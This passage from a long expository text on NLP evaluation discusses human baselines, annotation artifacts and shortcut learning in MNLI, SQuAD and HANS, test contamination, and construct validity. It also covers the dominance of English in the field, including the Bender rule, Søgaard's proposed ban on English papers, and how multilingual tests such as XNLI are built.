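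They also showed six WiC items to 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen. The majority disagreed with the official label on three. For one item, participants had to judge whether "line" has the same meaning in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line". The official answer is yes, but they voted no by 14 to 11. Six items are too few to estimate how many WiC labels are doubtful, but they show that a human score of 80 on WiC doesn't necessarily mean that people misread a fifth of the sentences.

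Testing people on a random sample of the questions makes the human score noisier but doesn't favour either side, so the objection about different items is weaker than it sounds. The lead has to be judged against that noise. On BoolQ, people scored 89.0 on 100 questions, with a standard error of 3.1 points, so the best system's 92.4 does not show that it was better than people. On ReCoRD, where people answered all 10,000 test questions, the best system scored 96.4 and people scored 91.7. That gap is too large to be due to chance, though people may have scored lower because they were poorly paid.

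Majority voting also favours people by raising their score, as ensembling does for models. Declerck and colleagues do not take this into account when they say that the comparisons limit human performance. If five workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 94% of the time. Real workers share some of their mistakes, so they gain less, but a majority-vote baseline is still higher than a typical worker's score.

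The best reply to the critique is therefore a narrower claim. By 2021, fine-tuned models agreed with these tests' official labels more often than briefly trained, paid workers did. That was a real change from 2018, and none of the four objections refutes it. But they do show that these results don't justify concluding that the models were better than people at understanding language in general. Declerck and colleagues concede that the evidence doesn't show that people were still better, either.

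Declerck and colleagues also reported that ChatGPT, tested in early 2023 without fine-tuning, scored well below the human baselines. On a task about causes and effects, it scored 58.0, while people scored 100. Models have improved greatly since then, but that doesn't make a weak human baseline more reliable. To improve the baselines, Declerck and colleagues recommend training and paying participants properly, describing who they were, and publishing each person's answers. Researchers could then use McNemar's test to compare a person with a system, as they can with two systems.

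## Whether a high score shows understanding of the text

When DeBERTa passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, quote this as an example of how companies stretch the meaning of a benchmark score. Even the more modest conclusion that a high-scoring model understands language needs an argument. If understanding a text means drawing the conclusions from it that a competent reader would draw, the argument has three premises:

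1. The items require understanding, so a system cannot answer them reliably without it.
2. The model answers by understanding the text and not by a shortcut that happens to give the right label.
3. The items represent the ways people use language.

A high score does not by itself show that a model understands the text, because a system can answer many of the benchmark items without understanding it. Researchers therefore check how the model reached its answers.

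### Answers that part of the item gives away

To create MNLI, online workers read a sentence and wrote three more: one that must be true given the first, one that might be true and one that must be false. People who write many such sentences develop habits. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) that these habits leave annotation artifacts, accidental patterns that a model can use to find the answer without the intended skill.

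One of their examples comes from SNLI, an older dataset that workers wrote in the same way. The first sentence describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. For the contradiction, the worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." For the sentence that might be true, the worker added that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. Workers can quickly contradict a sentence by inserting "not" and go beyond it by adding a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged the second habit, since their example had puppies running "to catch a stick".

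Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier, which counts words and pairs of adjacent words, on the second sentences alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test items and 53.9% of MNLI's matched items. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%. If the classifier could identify the label of some MNLI items and guessed at random among the three labels on the rest, then about 31% of the labels could be identified this way, since 31 plus a third of the other 69 makes 54.

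The best full system they tested scored 87.6 on the MNLI items that this classifier got right and 64.1 on those it got wrong. The cues therefore inflated the system's overall score of 77.0, but it was not relying on them alone, because 64.1 is almost twice what guessing would give. The items the classifier got wrong are harder than a set without cues would be, since they include some whose cues point to the wrong label.

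Other datasets have the same weakness. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found that models given only the second sentence did better than always choosing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets. Zyrianova and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Berzak and colleagues, in which machines could guess 47% of RACE answers from the question and options without the passage, compared with 25% by chance.

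### Sentences without nouns

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted whole classes of words to test how much of an item a system needs. Without its nouns, the pair "The ferry left late because of the fog" and "The ferry left on time" becomes "The left late because of the" and "The left on". In earlier experiments, people found many such items difficult or impossible to label.

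To compare systems with different starting scores, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that each one kept:

*R* = 100 × (score on altered items − chance) / (score on complete items − chance)

When every noun was removed, the accuracy of a version of RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI fell from 87.8% to only about 73%, giving it an *R* of 72. Seven large language models that answered without first writing out any reasoning kept between 36% and 70%.

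The same systems kept only 14% to 29% on *Adversarial NLI* (ANLI), a test in the same format for which workers tried to write sentences that would fool strong models. This contrast suggests that the high scores on damaged MNLI items come largely from MNLI itself. Grok 4.7, a model that reasons before answering, was an exception, keeping 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested it on only 400 items per task.

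### Items with doubtful answers

An item can also fail to measure reading because its official answer is wrong or debatable. Zyrianova and colleagues checked the high-school part of RACE's test set by hand. Of 3,424 questions about the content of a passage, only 200 had no fault in the passage, the question or the options.

That figure makes most of these faults seem more serious than they are. It includes stray spaces and punctuation errors, and 63% of the questions failed only because of errors in the passage. About 61% had at least one fault that Zyrianova and colleagues classed as severe, but that class includes ordinary grammar and spelling mistakes, which readers can often ignore. The 283 questions with overlapping options are a more serious problem, because more than one option may be correct. One person did most of the checking, so another team might classify the faults differently.

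Berzak and colleagues' human judges agreed unanimously that 18% of the RACE questions they saw had no unique correct answer. If that rate held for the whole test, a system that answered all the other questions correctly would still have to match the official answer on two-fifths of these to reach ALBERT's 89.4%. It could do so when two options are defensible, but those matches would be little evidence that it understood the text.

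Doubtful labels account for many of the remaining errors on MNLI. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 predictions by Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, that did not match the official labels. All 40 items were open to interpretation to some degree. For one of them, an earlier project had collected 100 human judgments, 31 of which matched the model's answer.

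### Distracting sentences in SQuAD

Because of these weaknesses in the items, a system could score well without understanding the text. To test whether systems actually took such shortcuts, researchers built new items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a misleading sentence to the end of SQuAD paragraphs. They made the sentences in four steps:

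1. A program changed key words in the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. The program chose a false answer of the same type as the real one, such as "Central Park".
3. It combined the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Online workers corrected the grammar, and other workers removed any sentence that conflicted with the right answer.

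According to one paragraph in SQuAD, John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in that game. A leading system correctly answered "John Elway", but after Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the paragraph, it answered "Jeff Dean".

They ran sixteen published systems on 1,000 questions and had online workers answer the same questions. The table gives F1 scores.

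| | Original paragraph | One random added sentence | Most damaging of up to five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen systems, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 |
| People, majority of three | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 |

The last column exaggerates the effect of the sentences because it takes the worst result from several attempts at each question, and people sometimes get one of five attempts wrong for unrelated reasons. With one random sentence, the systems lost about 29 points and people lost 3.4. The systems had evidently learned to look for a sentence that resembled the question, without checking whether it was about the same game or company.

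### Word overlap and the HANS test

The sixteen systems were older than BERT. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested BERT with HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs. In each pair, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The second sentence follows from the first in half of the pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The table lists the three shortcuts they tested for, each with a pair for which it fails.

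| Shortcut: assume entailment if the second sentence | First sentence | Second sentence | BERT's accuracy when the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| is an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| is a complete clause of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

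McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, where it scored 84%. On HANS, it answered "entailment" for almost every pair, so it was right at least 95% of the time when the second sentence did follow from the first. Online workers scored only 76% on HANS, so it is harder for people than MNLI, but their accuracy was nearly the same whether or not the second sentence followed. Three linguists averaged 97%.

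MNLI's training set has few examples that would correct BERT for assuming that a second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. Among pairs with this overlap, the second sentence follows in 2,158 and does not in only 261. About half of those 261 have a negation in the first sentence only, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could treat them as a special case and keep using the shortcut for other pairs.

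McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to about 100% in every HANS category, but its MNLI score barely changed, from 84.1 to 84.4. It was therefore impossible to tell from an MNLI score whether a model relied on word overlap or had learned to avoid it.

But the retrained model had not fully learned the sentence structures. When McCoy and colleagues left pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors" out of the retraining data, BERT got every such pair wrong. The data included many passive sentences labelled "not entailment", and BERT probably applied that label to all passive sentences.

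### How later models do on such tests

Fine-tuned models of BERT's generation still fail HANS. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT scored 52.4% overall in new runs, and 65.0% with the best of several methods for removing shortcuts. Small generative models can do just as badly. Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with about a billion parameters, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

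Larger models had improved a great deal by 2023. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested GPT-4 on samples from HANS without any fine-tuning. On pairs where the shortcuts fail, it scored 100% when the shortcut was shared words, 73.5% when it was an unbroken stretch and 80.0% when it was a complete clause. But other shortcuts still affected it. When the researchers added an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to the second sentence of MNLI items, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The addition doesn't change whether the sentence follows, but it contains "not", one of the words that MNLI's workers used to write contradictions.

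Misleading passages also remained a problem for models of that period. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when the researchers added four misleading paragraphs to questions that require several facts. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) reports that large language models repeated many errors that BERT-style models made on altered SQuAD passages.

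Results from 2025 depend heavily on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences nested inside one another. When models answered without reasoning first, they correctly identified what someone did 78.8% of the time for plausible events, but only 51.2% of the time for implausible ones. Plausibility had much less effect on the strongest models in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025). Six of them were over 95% accurate at judging whether a short argument was logically valid, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 99.6%, even though a valid argument can have an unbelievable conclusion.

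Talman and Chatzikyriakidis ran the most direct recent test of MNLI's cues. They took sentences from Wikipedia pages created after 1 September 2026 and had two language models write second sentences to pair with them. For some pairs, the models followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while for the others the instructions ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers then labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label. They tested eight other large language models on the remaining pairs.

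| | 168 items in MNLI's style | 148 items without the cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on complete items | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Above-chance performance kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Above-chance performance kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

The top row shows that these models can draw the right conclusion without the usual cues, and the other rows show that they can also use those cues when little else is left. Deleting the nouns leaves words such as "not" and "never", and the models then do better on items in MNLI's style. Keeping only nouns and verbs removes those words, and the advantage reverses. The items are easy, so the accuracies would probably be lower on a harder set, and in most cases only one volunteer checked each label. But in each test, every model evaluated showed the same pattern.

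The results on damaged items do not prove that a model relies on cues when the item is complete. A model could guess the answer from part of an item and still use the whole text when it is available. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that understanding the sentences is sufficient for a high MNLI score but not necessary.

They also found that, on yes-or-no questions about biomedical research, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the evidence passages, most likely because the models had already learned the answers. The same could happen with SQuAD, since a model trained on other text about John Elway may not need the paragraph.

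### Contamination

Contamination occurs when test items appear in a model's training text. If the answers appear there too, the model may reproduce them, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new items.

GLUE, SQuAD and RACE are especially likely to appear in training data because they are old and widely copied. BERT's training text was unlikely to contain the benchmarks' labelled items, but later models learned from text across the web, where the datasets have circulated for eight to ten years. Private test answers offer some protection, but RACE's test answers are public, and so are the answers to the development sets on which recent papers often report scores.

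Finding part of a test item in a model's training text does not show that the model was trained on the answer. SQuAD's paragraphs come from Wikipedia, so most models have been trained on them, but Wikipedia doesn't contain the questions crowdworkers wrote about them. Researchers therefore need to check whether this overlap raises scores.

Madaan and colleagues trained two models from scratch, which let them search all the training text for eight-token sequences from each test item. They compared each model's score on the full test with its score on the items with little or no overlap. The overlap had virtually no effect on the MNLI scores. This evidence comes mainly from the larger model, which had 70 billion parameters, because the smaller one never did better than guessing on MNLI.

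Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data of OLMo, a family of open models, for 13-token sequences from MNLI and ANLI. They found the first sentences of 21% of MNLI items, but only 1% to 4% of the longer second sentences in MNLI and ANLI. They then tested whether models handled damaged items better when the training data contained the first sentence. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about four. In some of the seven the models did better, and in others they did worse.

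Such evidence can easily mislead. In an earlier version of one of their tests, they hid a word in each item and asked a model to supply it. The model succeeded on 43% to 70% of sentence pairs, which looked like memorisation, but it had usually copied the word from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to between 23% and 35%.

The evidence so far suggests that contamination is not the main reason for high MNLI scores, at least in models whose training text researchers can search. The question remains open for other models, and for SQuAD and RACE, which neither team examined. Searches for exact sequences also miss paraphrased, reformatted or translated copies.

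### Whether a fixed set of tasks can represent language use

Even if models could answer every GLUE item only by understanding the text, GLUE might still test too narrow a range of abilities. Raji and colleagues call this a problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures what its users say it measures. They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. It has rooms such as "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

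GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues, rejecting some for practical reasons such as licensing, complicated formats or too little room for improvement. Raji and colleagues argue that a test of general ability should instead start from a theory of the skills involved. They point out that GLUE covers English, not language in general, and has no task on pragmatics, or how meaning depends on the situation. For example, "Can you pass the salt?" is usually a request. They also object that GLUE mixes knowledge of a language, which a speaker can reuse in any text, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit.

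They do not think more tasks would solve the problem. They recommend using benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or building sets of items that each test one feature. HANS and GLUE's own diagnostic set are both sets of this kind.

Their case against GLUE's choice of tasks is stronger than their case against fixed sets of tasks in general. A driving test is also limited, but an examiner can learn something from it about how a person will drive elsewhere, because the route includes the main situations that drivers meet. Nobody has a comparable list of the situations in which people use language, so GLUE's creators could not choose tasks that way. A better-planned benchmark could support a broader conclusion than GLUE does, though probably not one about language as a whole.

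Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued for repairing benchmarks. They asked for items that test the intended ability, reliable labels, enough items to detect small improvements, and measures that discourage socially biased systems. They admitted that the first is hard to check, writing in a passage that Raji and colleagues quote that "we know of no simple test" of whether a benchmark is valid.

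Bowman and Dahl were sceptical of the popular remedy of collecting items that current models get wrong. Such items guarantee low scores, but they may not measure the right skill. Results from *Adversarial NLI* (2019) support their concern. A RoBERTa model trained on ANLI scored 43.0 on the hardest part of the test when it saw both texts and 41.5 when it saw only the second, so the first text added very little. Guessing would score about 33. ANLI has become more informative as models have improved. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recorded an average of 77.9% for Grok 4.7 across ANLI's three parts.

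They suggest two simpler fixes: testing models on items written after their training text was collected, and publishing the score of a program that sees only the second sentence of each pair. Readers could then compare a model's 90% on MNLI with the 54% that a word-counting program gets from the second sentence alone, as well as with the 33% from guessing.

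## How much of the field's evaluation is in English

GLUE, SQuAD and RACE all test English, though none has "English" in its name. The "G" in GLUE stands for "General", but Wang and colleagues describe its tasks as English in their paper. RACE tests English as a foreign language. A record on all three therefore shows progress in one of the world's roughly 6,500 languages.

GLUE, SQuAD and RACE test only English, which is typical of research in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models. English accounts for 55% to 90% of the work at the main NLP conferences, depending on the conference and how the work is counted.

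### The Bender rule

In 2009, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the claim that systems that learn from data are "language independent." Such systems were then replacing ones built on hand-written rules, and some researchers made the claim because nobody had written facts about a particular language into them. In a 2019 essay for the online magazine The Gradient, Bender recalls objecting because researchers who test only on English keep the changes that raise English scores. After many rounds, a system may fit English closely even though it contains no rule of English grammar, and researchers cannot detect this from English scores alone.

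Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) describe one such case in *Square One Bias in NLP*. A 2018 program learned to analyse sentence structure without labelled examples. Other researchers later showed that its design favoured right-branching sentences, in which each phrase leads into the next, as in "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". The program therefore did better on languages like English, where such structures are common.

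In a longer 2011 paper, Bender told researchers to name the language they study, even when it is English, to remind readers that the method may work only for that language. Leaving it out, she wrote, gives the work a "false veneer of language-independence". For example, "our method improves question answering" is a broader claim than "our method improves question answering in English", although the evidence for both is the same.

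The advice caught on only in 2019, when several researchers independently named it after Bender. The Bender rule is usually worded "Always name the language(s) you're working on."

Bender calls the rule "the bare minimum". A paper can follow it without testing a second language, and the method it describes may still work only in English. But the rule prompts readers to ask which features of English the method depends on. Bender's essay lists several that many languages lack, including a fairly fixed word order, few forms of each word, and spaces between words. Spaces matter for SQuAD because its token F1 counts shared words. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so a program would first have to find where each word begins.

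### How often papers leave the language out

In *Do we Name the Languages we Study?*, Ducel, Fort and colleagues (2022) measured how often authors follow the rule. They checked 420 papers by hand from ACL, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, ten from each year between 1979 and 2020. They also checked 550 papers from LREC, a conference on language resources. A paper passed if it mentioned the language at least once.

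At ACL, 55% of the papers named the language and 32% should have but did not. The rule does not apply to the other 13%, which include theoretical work on no particular language. More than a third of the papers it does apply to therefore broke it. At LREC, only 8% of all papers broke the rule.

One version of the study's abstract says that only around half of ACL papers follow the rule, while the version in the association's online archive says that 30 to 40% do not. The second figure is fairer because the first in effect counts theoretical papers as breaking the rule.

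For about a third of the ACL papers that didn't name the language they studied, Ducel and colleagues could identify it from the name of a dataset, and it was always English. They also trained a program to classify all 13,931 papers in their collection. It estimated that the share of ACL papers naming a language stayed between 50% and 60% in almost every year, then rose in 2020. Bender's essay had appeared the year before, but a single year is too little evidence to credit it with the rise.

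Abstracts name the language even less often. In *Primum Non Nocere*, Schwartz (2022) searched 9,602 abstracts from the association's leading conferences and journals from 2013 to 2021 and found that 83% mentioned no language. Some of these papers name the language in the body and others are theoretical, so the figure mainly shows how little a reader can learn about the language studied from abstracts alone.

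### What the counts of English papers measure

Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues (2026), in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?*, provide the newest large count of papers by language. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, to classify 7,906 papers from six sets of conference reviews from 2023 to 2025. The model classed 6,152 of them (78%) as papers on English. Only 350 were on a single other language, 178 of them on Chinese. Another 1,236 covered several languages, and 168 involved no natural language.

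The table compares this count with earlier ones. The researchers Sabrina Mielke and Bender both examined ACL 2008, but got very different results.

| Papers examined | Who counted | What the figure means | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2008 | Bender | Share of studies on English | 63% |
| ACL 2008 | Mielke | Share of papers that include English | 87% |
| ACL 2016 | Mielke | Share of papers that include English | 90% |
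| 461 talks at ACL 2021 | Ruder and colleagues | Share of papers that test only English | 69% |
| 7,906 papers, 2023–2025 | Barkhordar and colleagues | Share of papers classed as English | 78% |

The two results for ACL 2008 differ because one paper can contain studies of several languages. Suppose a conference has ten papers, nine that test only English and one that tests English and nine other languages. All ten papers include English (100%), and nine test only English (90%). But if each language tested in a paper counts as one study, 10 of the 19 studies are on English (53%). Bender's 63% is a share of studies, but Schwartz repeats it as a share of papers, which makes English look less dominant in 2008 than it was.

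The studies in the last two rows used different methods, so the rise from 69% to 78% doesn't show that evaluation in English has become more common. Ruder and colleagues classified the papers by hand and recorded the languages used for evaluation. Barkhordar and colleagues gave the model little more than titles and abstracts, so it could miss languages that appear only later in a paper. They also counted a paper as English if its abstract named no language but mentioned an English test such as SQuAD or GLUE. That assumption is reasonable given what Ducel and colleagues found, and the model's labels matched human labels on 93 of 100 papers. The counts do show that English has remained dominant for nearly two decades.

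Counts that cover only the main conferences may understate how much work is done on smaller languages. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reports that most papers on languages outside the group with many speakers and institutional support come from LREC and workshops.

The standard experiment is narrow in more ways than its use of English. Ruder and colleagues found that 39% of the 461 talks measured success only by accuracy or F1. They also recorded whether each paper contributed to research on multiple languages, fairness, efficiency or interpretability (explaining how a system reaches its answers). Only 6.1% contributed to more than one of these, and most of those combined efficiency with multiple languages. Hardly anyone at the conference had therefore studied whether a method for making systems fairer also works outside English. New tests were not correcting the imbalance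 toward English, since 77% of the 35 papers on datasets and evaluation used only English.

### Counting by resources and by speakers

A count of papers doesn't account for how many people speak each language or what resources researchers have for it. Joshi and colleagues (2020) therefore grouped languages into six classes, which Schwartz's summary of the study says were based on the amount of labelled data and unlabelled text and the number of models available. They also examined about 44,000 papers, including papers from LREC and workshops, and found that the main conferences dealt mostly with the best-resourced languages.

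Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2021), in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*, took speakers into account. For each language, they divided the best published score on a task by the highest possible score, which gives a value *u* between 0 and 1. They then averaged these values over all languages, with a weight for each language that depends on its number of speakers, *n*:

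Weight of a language = *n*^τ / (sum of *n*^τ over all languages)

Global score = sum of weight × *u* over all languages

The exponent τ sets how much a language's number of speakers affects its weight in the global score. When τ is 1, each speaker counts equally, and when τ is 0, each language does. Suppose the world had three languages, with 900, 90 and 10 million speakers, and systems scored 0.9 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0 in the third. The global score would be 0.86 when averaged over speakers (τ = 1) and 0.47 when averaged over languages (τ = 0).

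The established multilingual tests that Blasi and colleagues used covered only 15 languages for entailment and 17 for question answering. If all languages count equally and untested ones score 0, perfect entailment scores in all 15 would give a global score of only about 0.002. Such a low score mainly reflects missing tests, since a system might work well in a language that nobody has tested.

### Why researchers choose English

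Blasi and colleagues found that the economic output of a language's users predicted the number of papers on that language better than the number of users did. Companies have a reason to build for rich markets, and university researchers also have reasons to test in English.

Work on English gets more visibility. Søgaard (2022), in *Should We Ban English NLP for a Year?*, points out that the Association for Computational Linguistics' wiki ranked part-of-speech taggers by their accuracy on a collection of English text, so the best system for Finnish could not earn a place on the list. GLUE, SQuAD and RACE also rank systems only on English.

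Citations may matter less than Søgaard suggests. He cites Blasi and colleagues as having shown that papers on languages other than English receive fewer citations, but the 2021 version of their paper reports that the number of languages in a paper does not predict how often it is cited. Authors who add a second language thus do extra work without gaining or losing citations.

Labelled data is also easiest to find in English. According to Bender's essay, a catalogue of language resources listed 961 for English in August 2019 and another 121 for American English. German came next with 216, and Mandarin had 103. A team working in a language with few resources may have to pay people to write the kind of test it could usually download in English.

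Søgaard replies that scarcity is often an excuse. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, learned from 40 gigabytes of text, and he argues that at least the 100 biggest languages have that much, based on an estimate of more than two million web pages in each. Two million pages would have to average about 20 kilobytes of usable text, or more than 3,000 English words, so the claim looks optimistic for languages near the bottom of that list. It also concerns unlabelled text for pre-training, which cannot replace a test with reliable answers.

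Reviewers, who help decide which papers a conference accepts, can add to the pressure. Bender observed that they often mistake the best result in English for the best result on the task, and then cannot judge a paper that lacks a comparison with that result. Barkhordar and colleagues again used a language model, which they had checked against 529 hand-labelled comments, to look for unfair comments about the choice of language in 15,645 reviews. It flagged 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and 0.4% of reviews of papers on English.

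About two-thirds of the flagged comments on the non-English papers were negative. The rest praised the choice of language without discussing the work. In the hand-labelled sample, the most common negative comment was a demand to show that a method works in other languages when the authors had never claimed it did. One reviewer wanted a paper about Korean to include Japanese.

Part of this gap may come from the definition of bias. A request for more languages counts as unfair only if the paper limits its claims to the language it studies. Papers on English often make broader claims, so the same request could count as fair criticism. But the public reviews come mostly from accepted papers, so if unfair reviews lead to rejections, the true rate is higher than 14.8%.

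The reliance on English starts in introductory courses. Ruder and colleagues asked teachers of these courses about the first experiment they set. In more than three-quarters of the 71 responses, the experiment used English data, although in about two-thirds of the classes most students shared a first language other than English.

### The case for testing in English first

Researchers have some good reasons for using English. To find out whether a new technique helps, they need to hold everything else constant, which is easier with a test that other teams have already used, as when RoBERTa's developers compared their model with BERT. Ruder and colleagues accept this advantage of a standard experiment, but they point out that a technique may help under some conditions and not others. Nobody will notice this if every team uses the same conditions. Since no team can test everything, they suggest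 that teams choose different conditions at random.

English is also useful to far more people than its native speakers. Bender's essay cites estimates of 379 million first-language and 753 million second-language speakers, or 1.13 billion in total, just above the 1.12 billion for Mandarin. A team that can run only one test therefore has good reason to choose English, where the data already exists. But English speakers were only about one in seven people in 2019, so their number is a weak reason to test only in English.

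When money is limited, it matters which language is tested next. On Blasi and colleagues' measure, Mandarin, Hindi and Spanish come first if every speaker counts equally. A compromise between counting speakers equally and counting languages equally favours languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba, which have many speakers and few good systems. Neither ranking supports another English test. A small budget also doesn't justify leaving the language unnamed, since naming it costs nothing.

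### The proposal to ban English for a year

Søgaard considers the usual arguments for English too convenient. If good data justifies working on English, then each new English dataset strengthens the justification, and the turn of other languages never comes. His paper borrows three remedies from climate policy:

- **Tradable quotas.** Laboratories would receive a limited allowance of English papers and could sell what they did not use.
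- **A tax.** Authors of papers on English would pay higher conference fees, for example, or lose points in review.
- **A temporary ban.** Conferences would reject papers on English without review for one year, much as some cities close their streets to cars on certain Sundays.

Søgaard leans towards the ban as the simplest of the three. ACL accepted 702 papers in 2022, and he argues that the same number of papers on other languages would be a large step forward. He thinks researchers would adapt easily because the field moves quickly.

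Søgaard responds to the complaint that nobody should tell researchers what to study by arguing that conferences already reject work on ethical grounds. Another objection is that students might suffer more than professors, since a lost year is a large part of a doctorate. He expects most students to adapt, and suggests giving each institution a small allowance of English papers if they do not.

Authors could also evade the ban by running an English dataset through a translation program. Søgaard expects few to do so, because many languages have their own datasets and researchers know the weaknesses of translated ones. This is probably too optimistic, since translation is the quickest way to get a test in a new language and a one-year deadline would make it more attractive. The ban might produce hundreds of papers that test models in another language but still use questions written for English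 speakers.

The conferences did not adopt the ban, as the 78% share of English papers between 2023 and 2025 shows.

### Many languages, few kinds of task

Tests in other languages have nevertheless become common. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) audited 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets and covering 219 languages. They used a language model to extract each dataset's details from its paper, then checked them by hand.

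The number of languages with tests overstates how well those languages are covered. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted the tests into 15 kinds of task, such as translation, question answering and mathematics, and grouped the languages using Joshi and colleagues' resource classes. The 10 languages in the top class have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task, while the 160 languages in the bottom three classes typically have tests for only one to three.

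For the languages with the fewest resources, translation makes up 29% of the entries in the audit, and sentiment and other classification another 25%. Coding, safety and following instructions account for about 1% each. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a model has been evaluated in such a language when the only evidence is that it translates simple sentences. Translating simple sentences is weak evidence that a model can answer a medical question or refuse a dangerous request.

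The audit is inconsistent about how many languages appear in only one benchmark. The abstract puts the share at 36%, and a later passage gives the number that appear in only one dataset as "48 of 219 languages (37%)". But 48 of 219 is 22%, and 36% would be about 79 languages. The paper doesn't make clear which is right. On either figure, at least a fifth of the languages have only one dataset, so nobody can check a result in those languages against a second one.

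The audit's results also depend on which benchmarks it sampled. About 15 of the 51 benchmarks focus on India, which helps to explain why Hindi is among the most frequently tested languages. Sub-Saharan Africa has the most tested languages of any region, 62, largely because of a few projects devoted to African languages. The audit found tests for two of Oceania's more than 1,400 living languages. Many of the existing tests start from English, since 56% of dataset-language pairs rely on translated material.

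Developers of new models report few multilingual test results. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the reports that accompanied 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Eight reports included no multilingual dataset, and only four included safety tests in languages other than English. The most popular multilingual datasets each appeared in only four reports. Someone choosing a model for Hindi will therefore find many tests in Hindi, but often no published scores on them from the model's developer.

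## Building a comparable test in another language

A Finnish team that wants an equivalent of an English benchmark can translate the English items, adapt them, or write new ones. A translated test asks the same questions in every language, but translation can change how hard they are, so scores may be less comparable than they look. A test written in Finnish from the start avoids that problem, but its questions may still be easier or harder than the English ones. In the audit by Uppadhyay and colleagues, 56% of the dataset-language pairs are translated from English, 36% are written in the language itself, and 8% are partly adapted.

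### Translating the English items

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *XNLI*, extended MNLI, GLUE's largest entailment task, to 14 more languages, from French and Spanish to Swahili and Urdu. MNLI's test answers are private, so they first had to make a new English test:

1. They took 250 sentences from each of ten text sources. The online workers who had written MNLI then wrote three second sentences for each, one per label, which made 7,500 pairs.
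2. Four other workers labelled each pair. For 93% of the pairs, at least three of the five labels agreed.
3. Professional translators translated the first and second sentences separately, so that no context from one would slip into the other.
4. The researchers copied the English labels to all the translations.

Translation kept the content the same across languages and saved the team from training writers in 15 languages, who might have interpreted the instructions differently. Other teams can extend such a test cheaply, as *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) did for Burmese.

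However, a copied label can be wrong after translation. In one pair, the second English sentence used "upright" to describe someone who was standing, so the correct label was entailment. The Chinese translation says the person was "sitting upright", which is a contradiction. To measure how common such errors are, Conneau and colleagues had two bilingual annotators label samples of the English and French pairs. They chose the official label for 85% of the English pairs and 83% of the French ones. The samples had at most 200 pairs per language, so the difference has a standard error of at least about 4 points. A real loss of several points could have gone undetected, and the check did not cover Chinese.

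Some words have no exact equivalent in another language. Korean has separate words for older and younger brothers, so a translator of "brother" has to specify which is meant. *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment with five languages, including Korean and Hungarian, in which translation programs distorted sentences containing such family terms more than other sentences.

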